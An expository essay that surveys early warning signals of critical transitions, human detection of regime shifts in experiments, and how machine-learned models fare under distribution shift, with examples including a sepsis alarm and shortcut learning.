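
### Signs of a break that hasn't happened yet

In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues drew wide attention to signals that might warn of a break even when no one has such knowledge. The idea is that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. Researchers call this *critical slowing down*.

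The earlier inflation example shows what would be visible. There, inflation closed half of any gap from its average each quarter. Suppose the pull towards the average weakens, so that it closes only a tenth. Each shock then lasts longer, and new shocks arrive before the old ones have died away. If a share *a* of each gap remains after one step, and the shocks are independent with variance σ², then

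variance of the series = σ²/(1 − *a*²),

and the correlation between one value and the next, the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, is *a*. With half of each gap remaining, the variance is 1.3σ². With nine tenths remaining it is 5.3σ², and with 99% remaining it is 50σ². So an observer who knows nothing about the mechanism could still see variance and autocorrelation rising.

Shallow lakes are the standard example. As nutrients from farms and sewage build up, a clear lake full of plants can suddenly turn cloudy with algae, and removing a little of the nutrients may not make it clear again. The lake may look healthy before it turns cloudy, but according to Scheffer's theory, it should recover more slowly from each disturbance.

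Some of the best support comes from an experiment described in the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased predation by fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake until its food web shifted. Variance and autocorrelation rose as the shift approached. The review also describes evidence from lake sediments that the water flickered between clear and cloudy for years before a lasting change.

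The experiment is more convincing than the sediments because the researchers chose the lake before they knew what would happen. Researchers often test warning signals on historical collapses, but as Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings explained in 2012, a system can also collapse through a run of bad luck, without having become less stable. In such a run the population drifts a long way from its usual level, which looks much like slow recovery. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance and found that the common signals appeared in them more often than they should. Someone who studies only collapses will then conclude that the signals predict collapse. They compared this to the prosecutor's fallacy, which treats the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence.

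*No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that tests on simulations and laboratory populations judge warning signals after the fact, whereas a manager has to act before knowing whether the species will survive. A signal is useful to a manager only if it appears before collapses and is absent from populations that will survive.

### Lakes and beehives

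O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested for both in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, using long plankton records from nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Kasumigaura in Japan. They first looked for *critical transitions*, the sudden changes that the theory covers, in which a small increase in pressure tips the system into another stable state. To qualify, a case had to show a jump over time, a jump in response to environmental conditions, and signs of two distinct states. Only four of the eighteen cases (plant and animal plankton in each lake) did. Several of the other lakes had changed abruptly, but not in that way.

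This gave them 44 series that were heading for a critical transition and 242 that were not. They then measured how often each method classified a series correctly:

| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several series combined, adding new data step by step | 59% | 71% |
| One series, adding new data step by step | 57% | 67% |
| One series, in a moving window | close to chance | 29% |
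| EWSNet, a machine-learning model | about 41% | about 41% |

Guessing would score 50%. The best result was 71%, with a 95% credible interval from 47% to 87%, so it could be due to chance. The methods were also tested under favourable conditions, because O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the way of removing trends and seasons that worked best for each method on the lakes that did change, which a manager could not do in advance.

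EWSNet's rates of missed transitions and false warnings depended heavily on how its training data were scaled, which its overall score does not show. One version recognised 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data but correctly cleared only 20% of the other series. Suppose one lake in ten is approaching a transition. Of 1,000 lakes, this version would raise a correct warning for 92 and a false one for 720, so only about 11% of its warnings would be true. A manager who already knew the chance was 10% would learn almost nothing from a warning. With its training data scaled differently, the model recognised only 12% of the transitions but cleared 77% of the other series.

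Plankton counts are noisy and infrequent, so they may be an unfair test of the theory. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used much denser data, from sensors that recorded the temperature inside ten beehives every 20 minutes. Bees keep a healthy hive near 35°C in summer, so other researchers had proposed temperature as a sign of the colony's condition. Five of the hives were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived.

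The team first checked whether critical slowing down should precede a colony's collapse. In three mathematical models of a colony, a slow rise in the death rate of foraging bees led to the kind of collapse that it should precede. They then simulated one of the models to see how much data an observer would need. With one year of observations, no lasting signal reached statistical significance, however often the observer took measurements. With a very long record, the signals became significant after about 1,600 days, but an infested colony can collapse within one or two years.

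They also tested how well each indicator separated the real hives that collapsed from those that survived. A common measure is the area under the *receiver operating characteristic* curve, which plots correct warnings against false ones as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that an indicator ranks a randomly chosen collapsing hive as more endangered than a randomly chosen surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Boettiger (2012) had already used such curves to compare indicators in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*.

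| Indicator | Daily averages | Every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The signals of slowing down often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. A plain fall in temperature did better than either signal, and using it requires no theory of tipping points. With only five hives in each group, these numbers are very uncertain, as Proverbio and colleagues stress, and I would not draw any conclusion from the difference between 0.57 and 0.66. The simulation is stronger evidence because it shows that the signals can come too late even when the theory is exactly right.

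### Breaks that give no warning

Many breaks should produce no slowing down even in perfect data. Critical slowing down needs a gradual pressure, small disturbances, and a system that recovers from them. Proverbio and colleagues list three kinds of abrupt change that don't fit:

- **A step change in conditions**, as when a factory switches to a new supplier of steel or a government adopts a new policy.
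- **A large random shock**, which pushes a system out of a state that was as stable as ever.
- **A pressure that rises too fast** for the system to keep up with it.

Most breaks in the engineer's factory are of the first kind. His tally also cannot show recovery slowing down if each part is good or bad independently of the last, because the record then contains no disturbances or recoveries.

Even gradual collapses can occur without the usual warning signals. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found this in fairly simple ecological models. A population of young and adult animals, for instance, may recover slowly from some combinations of disturbances and quickly from others, so whether a signal appears can depend on what the observer counts. They add that observers often learn what they should have counted only after the collapse.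 Conversely, *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals although no transition is coming.

More data will not solve either problem. *Early warning signals* (2013) distinguishes a signal that is present but too weak to detect from one that the mechanism never produces. An observer needs to understand the mechanism to know which case applies, but the signals were attractive mainly because they seemed to make that understanding unnecessary.

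A poor warning can still be worth having if acting on it is cheap. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that beekeepers might benefit from an imperfect alert that comes a month early. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of hives will collapse without treatment, treatment always works, and a warning appears in 60% of the hives that would collapse and 40% of those that wouldn't. An untreated hive then has a 27% chance of collapse if there is a warning and a 14% chance if there isn't. If treatment costs less than 14% of a hive's value, the beekeeper should treat every hive, and if it costs more than 27%, she should treat none. The warning affects her decision only if the cost is between those two figures.

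## How people respond to regime changes

Investors, shopkeepers and managers usually judge whether conditions have changed without the CUSUM charts that a factory can use. Even the best detection method takes time to pick up a change, so slowness alone doesn't show that they judge badly. To find out whether people respond as much as the evidence warrants, psychologists have designed simple artificial tasks in which they can calculate the right answer.

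### Two urns and a hidden switch

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) had a computer draw balls from a "red urn", which contained mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to a "blue urn", which contained mostly blue balls. After each draw, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened.

Forty people at the University of Chicago each played 18 rounds, with ten balls drawn in each round. In some rounds the two urns were nearly alike (60% red against 40% red), in others fairly different (75% against 25%) or very different (90% against 10%). The hazard rate, which is the probability of a switch before each draw, also varied between rounds and could be 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The screen showed the urns' proportions and the hazard rate throughout the round, so participants had all the information they needed to work out the answer.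 They earned up to ten cents per estimate, under a scoring rule that pays the most on average for honest estimates. At the end of each round, they learned whether and when the switch had happened.

The right answer comes from Bayes's rule. Let *p* be the probability, before the new ball, that the switch has already happened, *q* the probability of a switch at each draw, and *d* the ratio between the urns (1.5, 3 or 9). After a blue ball, the odds that the computer is using the blue urn are

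*d* × (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*) / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

After a red ball, we divide by *d* instead of multiplying. Suppose the first ball is blue. The probability of a switch is 3% if the urns are nearly alike and the hazard rate is 2%, but 69% if the urns are very different and the hazard rate is 20%. Because the same ball can lead to such different probabilities, a good judge has to pay close attention to the system that produced it.

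Massey and Wu predicted that people would show *system neglect*, attending mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produces it. Someone who reacts in much the same way in every environment will tend to overreact when signals are noisy and the environment is stable, and to underreact when signals are precise and the environment is unstable. They took the idea from work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky on how people weigh evidence. For example, if a coin favours either heads or tails by 70% to 30%, 32 heads in 60 flips is stronger evidence that it favours heads than four heads in five flips. Only the excess of heads over tails matters, and it is four in the 60 flips and three in the five. Yet people find the five flips more convincing.

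### How large the errors were

The estimates were 17 percentage points away from the Bayesian ones on average, though half were within 8 points. Participants earned $11.62 on average, and a perfect Bayesian would have earned $14.23.

In the noisiest and most stable setting, the typical participant raised the probability by 2.2 points after a blue ball, while Bayes's rule required 5.6. In the most precise and unstable setting, the typical rise was 11.6 points, and the rule required 23.1. The shortfall in points was much larger in the unstable setting, as system neglect predicts. But participants made half of the required revision in the unstable setting and about two fifths in the stable one, so the shortfall was slightly smaller in the unstable setting as a share of the required revision. Participants underreacted in eleven of the twelve settings. Massey and Wu stress that their hypothesis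 concerns only the difference between settings, but these raw figures are fairly weak support even for that narrower claim.

A fitted model gives better support. It measures which hazard rate and which ratio between the urns would make sense of people's estimates, if they otherwise followed Bayes's rule. Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, used the same kind of model when they repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner. The values that participants seemed to use can be worked out from the two sets of estimates:

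| True value | Massey and Wu | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate 1% | – | 3.7% |
| Hazard rate 2% | 3.4% | – |
| Hazard rate 5% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Hazard rate 10% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| Hazard rate 20% | 10% | – |
| Urn ratio 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Urn ratio 3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Urn ratio 9 | 5.6 | 3.5 |

In both experiments the true hazard rate varied tenfold, but people behaved as if it varied about threefold in the earlier one and less than twofold in the later one, as if they had started from a rate of around 5% and adjusted it too little. The later paper isn't an independent check, because George Wu is an author of both, but it did find overreaction in the noisiest and most stable setting.

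Random mistakes could produce some of this pattern. When the right answer is close to 100%, for example, nearly every mistake is an underestimate. Massey and Wu therefore ran a second experiment, with 32 students, in which they matched the right answers across settings. In one pair, a noisy and fairly stable system produces balls in the order red, red, red, blue, blue, blue, and a precise and unstable system produces red, red, blue, red, blue, red. The probability of a switch is about 41% in both cases, but only the first sequence looks like a change. Participants gave higher probabilities when the evidence for a change came from the sequence than when it came from the system, and 29 of the 32 mostly erred in the predicted direction. This is the most convincing of the three experiments, because mistakes that only pull answers towards the middle would affect both cases equally.

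In the remaining experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They were right 64% of the time, while a Bayesian would have been right 69% of the time, and they changed their predictions 42% more often than a Bayesian would. So people overreacted when they made choices, although they mostly underreacted when they stated probabilities. Massey and Wu suggest that someone stating a probability adjusts the previous figure too cautiously, whereas someone choosing a colour can't make a small adjustment.

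When students first predicted blue, the probability of a switch averaged 90% in the most precise and unstable setting, but only 11% in the noisiest and most stable one. A Bayesian would predict blue as soon as the probability passed 50%. Some of this gap comes from the design. With very different urns and a 20% hazard rate, one blue ball raises the probability for the next draw from about 20% to over 75%, so even an ideal predictor would rarely start close to 50%. When the urns are nearly alike, 40% of the balls from the red urn are blue, so a student might occasionally guess blue without believing that anything had changed.

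### Forecasting demand

Forecasters in business face a similar problem when sales jump. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, asked people to forecast a series of demand figures that received two kinds of shock. A temporary shock affects one period only, while a permanent one moves the level from then on. The best forecast adds a fraction of the latest error to the previous forecast, and that fraction is

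2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/*W*)), where *W* = *c*²/*n*².

Here *c* is the typical size of the permanent shocks and *n* that of the temporary ones. If there are no permanent shocks, the fraction is zero, and a forecaster should ignore the latest error. If permanent shocks are four times as large as temporary ones, the fraction is 0.94, and she should move her forecast almost all the way to the latest figure.

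Participants used a fraction of 0.39 in the stable condition and 0.70 in the unstable one. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”*, repeated these two conditions with 274 students at two other universities. They found fractions of 0.37 and 0.29 in the stable condition, and 0.79 at both universities in the unstable one. The errors were somewhat smaller than in the original study but were in the same direction. This is good evidence that the result is real, though the replication used the two extreme conditions, where forecasters have little room to err in the opposite direction.

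In the original study, the biases hurt performance more in stable environments than in unstable ones. A forecaster in a steady market can lose more by mistaking ordinary noise for a change than by missing a real one. Shewhart's control limits help protect engineers against mistaking noise for change.

### Learning how fast things change

In these urn experiments, people read the hazard rate off a screen. They might do better if they could learn it from experience. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) had 18 people choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a changing phase of 170 trials, the odds switched every 30 or 40 trials between 80% blue and 80% green. Half of the participants did the changing phase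 first.

The study measured each person's *learning rate*, the share of the latest surprise that goes into the next estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate).

The lower the learning rate, the more weight older outcomes keep. At a rate of 0.1, an outcome from ten trials ago counts about a third as much as the latest one, while at 0.5 it counts about a thousandth as much.

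People's learning rates were higher in the changing phase than in the stable one, whichever came first. Behrens and colleagues compared these rates with those of a Bayesian learner that uses only the outcomes to estimate how often the odds change and how certain that estimate is. Its learning rates were within one standard error of the human averages in both phases. According to the paper's supplement, it also predicted 87% of people's choices, against 85% and 86% for two simpler models whose learning rates the team had fitted to those choices.

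Later experiments support the main finding. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, a study of how people value delayed rewards, average learning rates were 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* reports that people adjust their learning rates separately for wins and losses, depending on which is changing.

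Behrens and colleagues concluded that people estimate and use volatility "optimally", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. With 18 participants, one standard error is wide enough to allow a real difference from optimal behavior, and the experiment had only two levels of volatility. People could raise their learning rate when volatility increases and still raise it too little across a wider range, as in the urn experiments. But people may also do better when they spend more than a hundred trials in one environment than when they read a new hazard rate every ten balls.

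Simple rules may explain how people come so close to a Bayesian calculation. Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating*, start from the principle that a surprise should count for more if a real change caused it. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, found that a mixture of a few rules, each with its own fixed learning rate, approximates the Bayesian answer and matches how people perform. This is like keeping several averages, each over a different span of past data, and shifting trust among them.

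Such models can be overinterpreted. According to *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults*, many of them assume that learning speeds up as uncertainty or volatility rises, so they cannot describe a person whose learning does not. This criticism does not apply to the basic result in Behrens and colleagues, because they also fitted a separate learning rate to each phase without assuming which would be higher.

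### What the brain scans add

Behrens and colleagues found that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, rose with estimated volatility when people saw the outcome of a choice. People with a stronger response there tended to have higher learning rates.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of system neglect in the brain. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down behind the forehead, reflected how sensitive each person was to the hazard rate. Activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions reflected sensitivity to the difference between the urns, but only after a ball that suggested a change. Control experiments make it unlikely that the ventromedial prefrontal results came merely from people typing larger numbers.

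The behaviour also supports this, since the people who misjudged the hazard rate most were not especially likely to misjudge the urns. System neglect may therefore be two separate weaknesses, and someone who learned to account for noisy signals might still ignore how often things change. But with only 30 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest connection between the two.

### When an expert's sense of change deserves trust

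Practice doesn't reliably correct these errors. In the urn task, system neglect was strongest in the first few rounds but persisted to the end. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to detect change*, studied the effect of experience in twelve environments and found clear improvement in some and almost none in others. How much people learned depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was.

This fits a more general conclusion in Kahneman and Klein's (2009) *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Daniel Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement. Gary Klein, as McKinsey's *Strategic decisions when can you trust your gut* describes, had instead studied how intuition helps people decide well under pressure, in firefighting and intensive care. The two agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has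 had a good chance to learn its regularities. They also agreed that confidence doesn't indicate whether those conditions hold, since an intuition feels much the same whether it comes from skill or from a lucky run.

After a regime change, experts may stay confident even though the patterns they learned no longer hold, because their confidence comes from years in the old regime. Recognising a regime change is a separate skill from predicting within a regime, and it is usually harder to learn because there are fewer examples to learn from. A machine operator may see thousands of parts a week but only a few worn tools a year, and a central banker sees recessions even less often. It is therefore reasonable to trust an experienced person's forecasts in ordinary times but doubt their feeling that ordinary times are continuing.

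### What the laboratory leaves out

The participants in the urn experiments knew that a switch could happen, how probable it was, and exactly what the new urn would contain. Someone facing a real regime change seldom knows any of this. Massey and Wu acknowledge that most people must work out the relevant probabilities themselves, and that their experiments tested only signals with two possible colours and a single, irreversible switch. Participants in the rectangle task had to learn more, but they too knew that recent outcomes mattered, and they saw changes often enough to get used to them.

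This makes it hard to say which error is more common outside the laboratory. A shopkeeper who has never thought of a particular change may not react to its early signs, however unstable his trade is. None of these experiments measures that failure. There is also usually no Bayesian answer to compare his reaction with, because nobody knows the true hazard rate.

Massey and Wu advise decision makers to spend more effort on finding out how precise their signals are and how often their environment changes. The engineer, for example, would check the gauge and the records of tool life before reacting to the latest box of parts. The advice is sensible where such records exist, but Massey and Wu's experiments don't test whether following it improves judgment.

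Real decisions also involve interests and costs that the experiments left out. A retailer with a lot of money tied up in shops may be slower than an online competitor to accept that customers have moved online. An observer who knows only that he waited can't tell whether he is deceiving himself or has decided that the evidence isn't yet strong enough to justify closing shops that would be expensive to reopen.

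## What happens to learned systems when the data change

A factory could use a machine-learned model instead of the engineer to make predictions. Such a model is a program whose internal settings a computer adjusts until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. It would be an inductive procedure like the straight rule, because it would infer unobserved cases from observed ones. Its reliability would therefore depend on circumstances in the same way, even though it would have no money invested in old shops and wouldn't get bored with a steady process.

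### The model's induction and the user's

Suppose developers train a model to predict which patients in a hospital have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They have 10,000 patient records, train the model on 8,000 chosen at random, and test it on the other 2,000, where it is right 95% of the time. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, find two inductions in this procedure. The model generalises from the 8,000 patients, and the test measures how well. People then infer that the patients on the wards where they will use the model resemble those in the test records. The test provides no evidence for that inference, because all 10,000 records came from the same hospital in the same years.

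Spelda and Stritecky argue that nobody can show this human inference to be reliable without circular reasoning. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees about new cases only if they are i.i.d. with the training data, or at least *exchangeable*, meaning that the order of the cases does not affect the probabilities. Both conditions are claims about unseen cases, so they also need inductive support. Spelda and Stritecky therefore use Schurz's theorem to defend the inference only as optimal, provided that people follow the training methods that have worked best in use.

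The argument rules out reliability only if reliability must be defended without using induction. If the hospital finds that a second hospital uses the same laboratory equipment and admits similar patients, it has the kind of reason Norton describes to expect similar accuracy there. That reason rests on further inductions, as do the hospital's reasons for everything else it does.

Still, the fallback position depends on records of how models performed in use, which are much scarcer than test scores. Spelda and Stritecky want developers to publish these records on leaderboards. When results arrive late, users will follow outdated records and do worse in the meantime. Sometimes results never arrive. For example, when astronomers use a model to reconstruct an image of a distant object from sparse radio signals, nobody can go to the object to check the image.

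### Three kinds of shift

The sepsis model takes inputs such as age, temperature and heart rate, and its output is the chance that the patient has sepsis. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it meets in use. It can take several forms:

- *Covariate shift*: the inputs change, but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. The hospital starts admitting many more old people, but a 75-year-old with given readings is as likely to have sepsis as before.
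- *Label shift*: the share of patients with sepsis changes, but patients with sepsis have the same range of readings as before, and so do patients without it.
- *Concept shift*: the relation between input and outcome changes. A new virus causes fever and a fast pulse without sepsis, so the same readings now indicate a lower chance of sepsis.

Covariate shift is the easiest kind of shift to correct. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang et al., 2025) describes the standard remedy, which weights each training example by its probability in the new setting divided by its probability in the old one. If 20% of the training patients were over 70, and 60% of the new patients are, each older patient in the training data counts three times and each younger one counts half. The method works only if the training data include enough older patients to learn from.

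Label shift changes the probability that a patient flagged by the model has sepsis, but anyone who knows the new share of patients with sepsis can calculate the new probability. Suppose the model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. If 5% of all patients have sepsis, about 30% of the flagged patients have it. If the share rises to 20%, about 67% of them do.

No such calculation corrects for concept shift. The hospital has to find out which new patients turn out to have sepsis, because the readings alone can look exactly as they did before.

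### A limit on the error in a new place

Theorists have tried to state in advance how badly a model can do after a shift. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model that sorts cases into two classes,

target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + λ.

The source is where the model was trained, and the target is where people will use it. The divergence *d* is twice the largest difference between source and target in how often two models of the same type disagree. Suppose the pair with the largest difference disagrees on 10% of patients at the old hospital and 30% at the new one. Then ½*d* is 0.2, so *d* is 0.4. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, adding the error rates at the two hospitals, that any single model of that type could achieve. If the model in use has a source error of 5% and λ is 2%, the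 target error is at most 5% + 20% + 2%, or 27%.

The proof takes three steps:

1. At the new hospital, our model can be wrong only where it disagrees with the best joint model or where the best joint model is wrong.
2. The two models disagree at most 20 percentage points more often at the new hospital than at the old one.
3. At the old hospital they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

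Adding these up gives our model's error at the old hospital, the 20 points, and the best joint model's errors at both.

The true error is often far below the bound, because *d* reflects the worst pair of models, which may not include the model in use. More flexible types of model have more pairs, so *d* tends to be larger. Later theorists tightened the bound by fixing one member of the pair as the model in use, as *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) explains.

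A more basic problem, as *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) points out, is that users cannot observe λ without outcomes from the new hospital. Concept shift enters the bound through this term. If the two hospitals had identical readings but every diagnosis were reversed, *d* would be zero and λ would be 100%. A hospital that measured only the inputs would see no divergence and might assume that λ was small. The bound is therefore least informative about concept shift, which is also the hardest kind of shift for users to correct.

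### Accuracy on the line

Early experiments were more encouraging than the theory. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types and tested each on familiar data and on data from a different source. On a suitably stretched scale, the two accuracies fell almost exactly on a straight line. For a new collection of small photographs made much like the old one, the line explained 99.5% of the variation between models. For satellite images it explained 98.4%, even though the training images dated from 2002–2013 and the new ones from 2016–2018.

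Models usually did worse on the new data, but the line means that the model with the better ordinary test score is usually also better elsewhere. A developer could therefore rely on the ordinary test to choose between two models, even without knowing how much accuracy would drop.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. Among models trained to recognise tumours in tissue slides, those that scored 95% on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from another hospital. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and the test on familiar slides did not show which models depended on those differences. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relation can reverse when the training data contain errors and many irrelevant features, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse elsewhere.

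A positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can also hide a negative one within part of the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from another. Across all the new images, the correlation was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the total, it was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on these. The models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest.

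A computer picked out that subset by searching for images that would make the correlation negative. The negative correlation also appeared in models that had played no part in the search, while randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The search largely failed on some datasets. In one collection of drawings and photographs, it found a clear reversal in only about 6% of the images. The result proves that such groups exist and are sometimes large, but it doesn't give a hospital a way to know beforehand which of its patients belong to one.

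*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, presented in 2026, goes further and attributes the straight lines to the choice of datasets. It argues that most of the popular datasets contain no shift that would harm a model for relying on an unstable feature. If this is right, the 2021 finding still describes many everyday shifts fairly well, but developers shouldn't expect it to hold for the shifts that worry them most.

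### Language models

Language models train on so much text that it is harder to say what counts as unfamiliar. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's error on familiar text predicted its error on unfamiliar text better than several measures of its internal structure did, which fits the 2021 pattern. But performance on one unfamiliar test is a poor predictor of performance on another.

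Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, gave language models extra training on 128 examples of a reasoning task, in which the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then tried the models on seven other collections of sentence pairs. Two of the models compare as follows, where guessing would score 50%:

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
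|---|---|---|
| SNLI (the collection used for training) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT coped well with the new material in MNLI but did no better than guessing on PAWS, so testing it on MNLI alone would have been misleading. Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether a model that did better on one new test than its score on familiar data predicted would do so on the others. The relation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, with no consistent pattern across models. They studied one task and fairly small, older models, so the result may not extend to the strongest current systems.

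Users' requests change too. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, simulated this with a million real prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They trained small language models on prompts from one period, region or group of users and tested them on prompts from another. For comparison, they trained the same models on prompts like those in the test, and a third model judged whose answer was better. Across 192 such settings, the models trained on prompts from a different period, region or group lost 73% of the comparisons on average.

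The 73% is the share of comparisons lost, not the size of the fall in quality. Two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons, or fewer if there were ties, and a judge can consistently prefer one answer even when the difference is small. The experiment shows that training on the right users helps, but not how much worse off the users would be without it.

### A sepsis alarm in use

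Hundreds of American hospitals have used a sepsis prediction model that the company Epic supplies with its patient-record software. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The area under the model's receiver operating characteristic curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing, was 0.63 at Michigan, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model would have flagged 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

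Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two sides defined sepsis and dated its onset. This problem is common when judging deployed models, because a changed definition of the outcome looks just like model failure.

The same alarm was still in use when the COVID-19 pandemic clearly changed hospital conditions. A second study by Wong and colleagues found that, across 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% in the weeks after the first COVID-19 cases. Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020. The increase doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate, since severe COVID-19 can lead to sepsis and hospitals had sent many healthier patients home. But staff had to respond to every alert before anyone could determine whether accuracy had fallen.

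### Shortcut features

Models often fail after a shift because they have learned a *shortcut*, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection to it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained to distinguish cows from camels. If most of the cows in its photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, the model may classify the ground instead of the animal. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes other shortcuts that researchers have found, including image textures, rare words and habits of clinical record-keeping.

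Ordinary training adjusts the model to make as few errors as possible on average, so any feature that reduces errors helps, including a shortcut. A random test set contains the same shortcuts as the training set, so a model that relies on them can still score well. In this respect the shortcut resembles Goodman's "grue". "Cow" and "animal on grass" fit the photographs about equally well, and more photographs of the same kind won't provide evidence for one over the other.

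Developers can use exceptions, such as cows on sand, to teach a model to separate cows from grass, if they can find them. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for exceptions without human labels by slightly disturbing each training image. Images that fit the shortcut share a general rule, so the model's answers to them are stable. The model has to fit each exception separately, so its answers to those tend to flip more easily. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land, giving the exceptions more weight in training raised accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classified least accurately from 57.3% to 80.8%. With human labels for every combination, accuracy reached 85.8%. The method requires some exceptions in the training data.

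### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Another approach uses data from several places and keeps only the relations that hold in all of them. Suppose developers have X-rays from two hospitals of equal size and must base a model on one of two features. A shadow on the lung gives the right diagnosis in 80% of cases at both hospitals. A mark left by the portable scanner, which staff use for the sickest patients, is right in 95% of cases at one hospital and 80% at the other. Ordinary training would choose the mark because it is right 87.5% of the time overall. *Invariant risk minimisation*, proposed by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, looks for features that support the same best prediction rule in every training environment, so it favours the shadow. At a third hospital that uses the portable scanner for everyone, the mark would be worthless, but the shadow might still work.

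Spelda and Stritecky object that users must still assume that the variation they meet will stay within the variation among the training hospitals. If both hospitals had used the portable scanner in the same way, the mark would also have passed as a stable relation. The developers would then be like the cook who had only boiled water at sea level. Spelda and Stritecky compare the method to Reichenbach's straight rule, applied to whole environments instead of single events.

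Methods designed for changing environments have a mixed record in tests. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven collections of images from varied sources, and carefully done ordinary training matched or beat the specialized methods. But if, as the 2026 paper on misspecified benchmarks argues, most popular datasets contain no harmful shift in their shortcuts, these tests were unlikely to reveal the value of a method that removes shortcuts.

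Choosing the best corrected model is also difficult. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that scores on the data used to choose a model considerably overestimated how well the chosen models did on the final test. Those data may contain only a handful of exceptions. If there are two, a developer who tries enough versions will find one that gets both right by luck.

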